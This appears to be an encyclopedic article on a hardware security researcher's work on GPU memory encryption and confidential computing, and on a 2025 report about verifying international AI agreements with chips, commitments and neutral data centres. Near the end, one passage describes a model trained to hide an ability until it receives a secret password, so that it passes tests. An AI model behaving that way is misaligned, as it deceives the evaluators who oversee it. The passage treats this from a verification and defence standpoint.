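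The team modelled an Nvidia Volta GPU with 4 GB of protected memory. They tested programs that use memory heavily, mostly for scientific computing and graph analysis. Programs limited by calculation would gain less. The team didn't test large AI models, and the first technique's performance on them would depend partly on how often their values repeat.

Salus, which Awad and his colleagues published in 2024, deals with GPUs that use additional memory connected through CXL. Data move between the GPU's fast memory and this larger, slower pool. Ordinary counter-mode encryption ties data to an address, so each move requires decrypting and re-encrypting them. Yang (2026) describes the same problem when data move between a processor's memory and a GPU's, and notes that the encryption adds to an already significant delay. Salus reduces the re-encryption work by not tying the security metadata to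 the data's physical location.

### OSCAR and its projects

Awad's group at Oxford, OSCAR, has UK government funding for two projects that continue this work. Both funders are civilian, whereas most of his American funders were military.

Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, funds the first project. The University of Oxford's October 2024 job advert, *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Secure Computer Architecture*, describes work to extend confidential computing to some functions of memory systems. The work aims to help memory manufacturers offer security guarantees that would slow a machine down more if another component provided them. ObfusMem was based on much the same argument. The advert offered a 20-month post, preferably starting in January 2025, and asked for both simulations and prototypes on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The prototypes would go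 a step further than the NVM papers.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds the second project, on new attacks and defences for chiplets. These are small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package to make a larger processor. They may come from different companies, so a designer can no longer assume that everything inside the package is trustworthy. In August 2025, the University of Oxford advertised a two-year post on the project, with a possible third year (*Postdoctoral Researcher in Secure Computer Architecture*, 2025).

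One of the group's doctoral students, Nureddin Kamadan, works on confidential computing and on connecting accelerators securely. He previously studied at Georgia Tech, where he demonstrated new Rowhammer attacks that worked even on server memory with error-correcting codes, according to the University of Oxford's page *Nureddin Kamadan*. Rowhammer attacks change bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells.

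Awad and Ahmad Atamli of the University of Southampton also organised a workshop on confidential computing, ConfAD, at University College on 8 May 2026. The speakers came from universities and from companies including Microsoft, Qualcomm and HPE. The *Call for Contributions* invited work on what to trust in a processor made of different chiplets, on accelerators that handle confidential data, and on confidential computing for large language models. It was the workshop's first year, and the organisers relied heavily on people they knew. Eight of the nine programme committee members, including the two organisers, worked at Oxford or Southampton or had written papers with Awad.

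### Recent papers

Awad and Atamli had already worked together on the speed of confidential computing. A TEE must keep out even the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, so the processor checks every memory access against an extra table of who may use each page. Wang, Zilberman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Virtual Memory Support for Confidential Computing Environments* that translating one address inside a virtual machine can take 24 memory reads. Each read needs a check, as does the final access to the data, so a single request can require 50 memory accesses.

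The team first ran graph-analysis programs on a real AMD processor. Turning on SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential computing technology, reduced instructions per cycle by an average of 24.5%. This drop reflects everything SEV-SNP does, such as encrypting memory, so the team used simulations to study the checks separately. If a machine without virtual machines or checks runs at a speed of 100, adding virtual machines reduces it to 83.6, and adding the simplest form of checking reduces it further to 62.2.

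Wang and colleagues' best design brought the speed back to 74.1 by keeping recent check results in two small caches, one for address translation and one for data. They report a 12% improvement, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the improvement relative to the unoptimised machine is about 19%. They also report a 6% gain over Shelter, the best earlier design they compared.

Speed depends heavily on how compact the table is. With two bits per page, one cache entry covers 256 KB of memory. With 16 bytes per page, as in a design modelled on AMD's, an entry covers only 4 KB, and the best speed fell to 70.1. The simulations used a single processor core running one thread, so they don't show how the caches would perform with many customers at once.

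Awad's University of Oxford staff profile lists several other recent papers. Delta Counter continues the work on reducing how much GPU bandwidth encryption counters use. CryptoBTB concerns the branch target buffer, where a processor records the destinations of past jumps in a program so that it can guess the next one. One form of Spectre manipulates these guesses. Another paper, on memory for running large language models, combines fast but expensive high-bandwidth memory with slower but much cheaper flash, and has the hardware manage both.

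## Contribution to AI governance

Awad's hardware security research is relevant to AI governance because the features that help a customer trust a rented server could also help one country check what another is doing with its AI chips. His main documented contribution to the field is a 2025 report he co-wrote with 26 others.

### Affiliation and authorship

Awad is a Faculty Affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which works on both the technical and policy sides of AI governance. According to its *About* page, Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, and Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning, co-lead the initiative. An older University of Oxford profile lists Awad as a Research Affiliate. It is undated but mentions an editorship that began in February 2025, so it dates from then or later. Neither that profile nor his current Oxford one describes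 how he became involved or his views on AI policy.

Nureddin Kamadan, a doctoral student in Awad's group, is also an affiliate. According to his University of Oxford profile, he is interested in the security and reliability problems that arise as AI comes to depend on complex mixes of hardware.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), which the initiative published on 3 July 2025, considers which international agreements on AI would allow verification, meaning any process by which states assess whether others are keeping an agreement. Awad is listed last among the authors. According to a note on the title page, names appear in roughly descending order of contribution, everyone listed supplied ideas or writing, and authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. His part was therefore probably small, and the conclusions below are not necessarily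 his.

It is hard to tell what Awad contributed. The ten-page bibliography includes none of his papers. The passages on encryption, attestation and confidential computing are closest to his field, but other authors also knew this material. Ahmad Atamli, who comes just before him in the author list, later organised the ConfAD workshop with him, and Onni Aarne had already published on using AI chips for governance. Awad may have met the initiative through Noa Zilberman, his colleague and co-author at Oxford. The bibliography lists a report that Zilberman wrote for it with Trager, Osborne and others in March 2024, two months before he arrived.

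### Transparency and security

States often refuse to limit themselves unless they can tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Harack and colleagues conclude that some AI agreements could be verified now, such as those to pool resources for a shared project. Rules about what data centres compute can't yet be verified, but could be after a few years of serious work. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very difficult to verify.

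They estimate that a "crash program" covering a few important data centres would take about a year, and that a broader system would take one to three years of intense effort. Both estimates are judgements about a technology that nobody has assembled, and both assume that governments want it.

The main obstacle is that an inspection can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. With AI, a complete list of chip locations could show a rival where to strike a military's computers, and inspecting training data could expose state or company secrets. A check that revealed only whether the state had complied would avoid this problem, and Harack and colleagues look for ways to come close to that.

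The focus is on chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. There are also too many chips to examine often, since Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from the hardware itself.

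### On-chip and off-chip mechanisms

Engineers could build the verification hardware into the AI chip. Harack and colleagues call this an on-chip mechanism. A new one would be slow to have any effect because chip companies would have to design and manufacture it, and the new chips would then need several years to become a meaningful share of those in use.

Rivals would also struggle to trust it. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and there is no known way to examine them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors could take apart a sample, but they would have no way to prove that the remaining chips are identical. They could instead watch the chips being made, but companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, would be reluctant to expose their trade secrets.

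An off-chip mechanism, for example in network equipment, can use simpler chips that two states build together in an older factory or that each state can examine afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest that such equipment might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. That estimate looks optimistic given their own warning that the difficulty, cost and time of a large network-based scheme are unknown.

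AI chips exchange so much data while training a model that simple hardware may be too slow to record it all. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest recording only what enters and leaves a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work on one task. They leave open how large a pod can be before too much happens unseen inside it.

### Two routes to a private check

Both routes they propose use cryptographic commitments. To commit to a file, a state computes a hash of it and gives the hash to its rival. The hash is short and doesn't reveal the file. If the state later presents the file for checking, anyone who sees it can recompute the hash and compare the two hashes, so the state can't substitute another version.

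In the first route, the commitments come from the confidential computing features of existing AI chips. Attestation would cover the inputs and outputs as well as the code. Some of Nvidia's leading chips already have these features, so states could begin without waiting for a new design, but older chips lack them.

The second route is to put the recording equipment in the network. The equipment keeps a full copy of the traffic for the state that owns the data centre and sends commitments to the other state. A later check can rerun a computation to see whether the recorded results follow from the recorded inputs. This can work with older chips and with chips that the other state doesn't trust.

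Either way, the owner must eventually submit its data for checking. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country, which both states would help build, secure and monitor. Its computers would use confidential computing to keep each side's secrets from the other. The second route therefore does not rely on confidential computing during training, but still needs it for the check.

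### A worked example

Suppose states A and B agree not to train AI models on data about making chemical weapons, and to use no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on any one model. A wants to show that its new model complies. The steps below combine parts of Harack and colleagues' scheme, though the treaty and its numbers are invented.

1. Inspectors from both states confirm that A's data centre contains the equipment A has declared. They install cameras and other sensors to detect later tampering.
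2. A writes a training plan, which sets out the data, algorithms, settings and starting values for the model. It sends B a commitment to the plan.
3. A trains the model. The AI chips (in the first route) or the network equipment (in the second) produce commitments to the data, the code and the versions of the model that A saves along the way. B receives the commitments and A keeps the full record.
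4. A sends the plan and the record, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. B sends its own secret tests.
5. The computers there recompute the commitments. If A has replaced the real training data with a harmless set, the hashes won't match.
6. They search the data for banned material, add up the operations and run B's tests on the finished model.
7. Both states learn whether A passed, and the computers delete the sensitive data.

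Matching hashes show that A has handed over what the equipment recorded. In case A tampered with the equipment, the neutral centre can also repeat a sample of the training, since repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original. Suppose the record has 1,000 sections and A has falsified 100 of them. If the centre repeats 50 sections chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is about 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 0.5%. If A has falsified only one section, the chance of missing it is 95%. A violation could be brief, because changing a finished model takes far less computing than training it.

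Repeating the same training may also give slightly different results even when nobody has cheated, because the hardware's calculations vary slightly. The centre would have to accept small differences, and a careful cheat might hide changes among them. Developers may not yet be able to make training on the most advanced chips exactly repeatable, at least without slowing it down.

By the time of the check, A could already be using a forbidden model. To prevent this, the two states could lock A's chips until the neutral centre has approved the training plan. They could also encrypt the finished model with a key from each state, so that A cannot use it until B releases its key. This would give B a good deal of power over a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so A might well refuse.

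B's tests have to stay secret, or A could train its model to pass them, but A needs to know that the tests won't copy its data. A could inspect the program that runs the tests and limit what it sends out. Harack and colleagues also suggest using published tests to check that the secret ones do what B claims, but they treat this as an open research question. Human assessors could settle unclear cases and be allowed to report only a yes or a no. Assessors can't delete what they have seen, as a computer can, so Harack and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases they might have to live and work in isolation for years.

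### What Awad's field can supply

Awad's research is most relevant to the first route, where A, the possible cheat in this example, has the machines in its own building. He has studied this threat of physical access since his doctorate. Attestation shows B which code a machine has loaded, but if A could alter the memory afterwards, the signed evidence would still describe the original code. Memory encryption and replay protection are meant to prevent this. In the neutral data centre, the same protections would help keep A's model hidden from B and B's tests hidden from A.

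Large models are spread across many chips, so data must also be protected as it moves between them. Harack and colleagues note that most AI hardware could not encrypt its fastest connections, but that this was changing. In early 2025 Nvidia advertised that its Blackwell chips could run confidential computing across large groups of GPUs at nearly the speed of unencrypted work. Harack and colleagues repeat this claim without testing it, and list the loss of performance as a subject for further research.

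The overhead would depend on what the chips protect against. A scheme for verifying treaties would probably need tamper checks as well as encryption, because the owner of the machines has a reason to tamper. Plutus reduces the overhead of these checks, but only in simulations of a single GPU, so it doesn't show whether the overhead of full protection would be acceptable across thousands of GPUs.

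A more basic problem with using Awad's designs for a treaty is that they require trust in at least the processor or GPU chip, and a state may not trust a chip from a rival's company. Harack and colleagues raise this objection mainly against new on-chip mechanisms, but it also applies to chips already on sale. The first route depends on a secret key inside each chip. If B suspected that A had obtained copies of the keys, it would have no reason to believe the signatures. Supervising manufacture and installation could help, but would bring back the problem of trade secrets. Awad's chiplet project deals with a related problem of trust inside a single package.

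Several of the scheme's other needs fall outside hardware security altogether:

| Need | What might meet it |
|---|---|
| Keeping data secret and unaltered during a computation | Memory encryption, tamper checks and TEEs |
| Showing which code ran | Attestation, if the chip's key is safe |
| Confirming that a data centre contains only the declared equipment | Inspectors and continuous monitoring |
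| Finding undeclared data centres | Intelligence, satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales |
| Recognising a dangerous model | Better tests of what AI models can do |
| Getting states to take part | Political will |

Undeclared data centres are the most serious of these gaps. Even with perfect evidence from A's declared chips, B learns nothing about chips in a building it doesn't know exists. Large data centres use a lot of electricity, which can help to reveal them, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency. They say that if a perfect system covers 80% of a rival's hardware, how worried a state should be depends on the purpose of the agreement. The remaining 20% might be tolerable under a ban on very large models, but it would not be under a ban on something that needs few chips.

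They also acknowledge that nothing will happen without political will. Better hardware can make inspection easier to accept, but a government that wants to keep its freedom of action will still refuse.

### Objections and replies

Sceptics doubt that confidential computing could withstand a determined state. An attacker with physical access can defeat the protections of a trusted execution environment, and Nvidia did not intend those in its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues cite *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, an April 2025 paper by O'Gara and others, which also emphasises this weakness. They also cite a finding by the research organisation RAND that few institutions, if any, can defend themselves against sustained attacks by the most capable states.

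Harack and colleagues mainly reply that the chips would not have to resist attack alone, because an attacker would first have to get past the inspectors and sensors watching the hardware. States could also use both routes at once, with separate keys, so that a cheat would have to defeat two systems undetected. This is a reasonable answer for a building that both sides can monitor closely, but each new sensor or connection could also be used to steal data. Harack and colleagues accept that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build a neutral data centre that is both secure enough and open enough to monitoring.

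Another objection is that verifying AI agreements would be politically infeasible. According to Harack and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reached this conclusion in a 2023 article, *Dual Use Deception*. Harack and colleagues reply that such earlier work did not consider methods that check data without revealing it. This reply depends on how well those methods work. A state that doubts confidential computing will still expect its secrets to leak, and so will have the same reason to refuse.

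Militaries would be the hardest to persuade, because they want to hide where their chips are. For them, Harack and colleagues suggest putting a data centre in a shipping container, an idea they call highly speculative. Both states would inspect the container, and its owner would then move it to a secret location while its hardware kept sending evidence. Its signals might give away its position, and repairing a broken chip could mean bringing the whole container back for inspection.

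The scheme is also less effective for AI that uses outside tools. If a model browses the internet while it works, the neutral centre may not be able to fully reconstruct what data entered and left. Harack and colleagues say that their approach is not sufficient on its own for such computations and that the problem may have no solution. This is a large gap because AI models now routinely work as agents, using the web and other software to complete tasks. It affects the use of models more than their training, which can take place in a closed data centre.

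A state could also train a model to hide an ability until it receives a secret password, so that the model passes B's tests and breaks the rules later. Better chips would not expose this, but an accurate record of the training might, because the centre could examine the data and code used to teach the model to respond to the password. This is one of the better arguments for verifying how a state trained a model as well as testing the result.

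Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually avoid many of the doubts about hardware. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement about some data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A could produce one on its own computers, and B could check it without trusting A's chips. In 2025, Harack and colleagues considered these proofs impractical at scale because they needed an enormous amount of computing, and it was unclear how many of the questions in an AI agreement the proofs could be used to answer. The researchers wrote that if that changed, the proofs might quickly replace much of what they had proposed.
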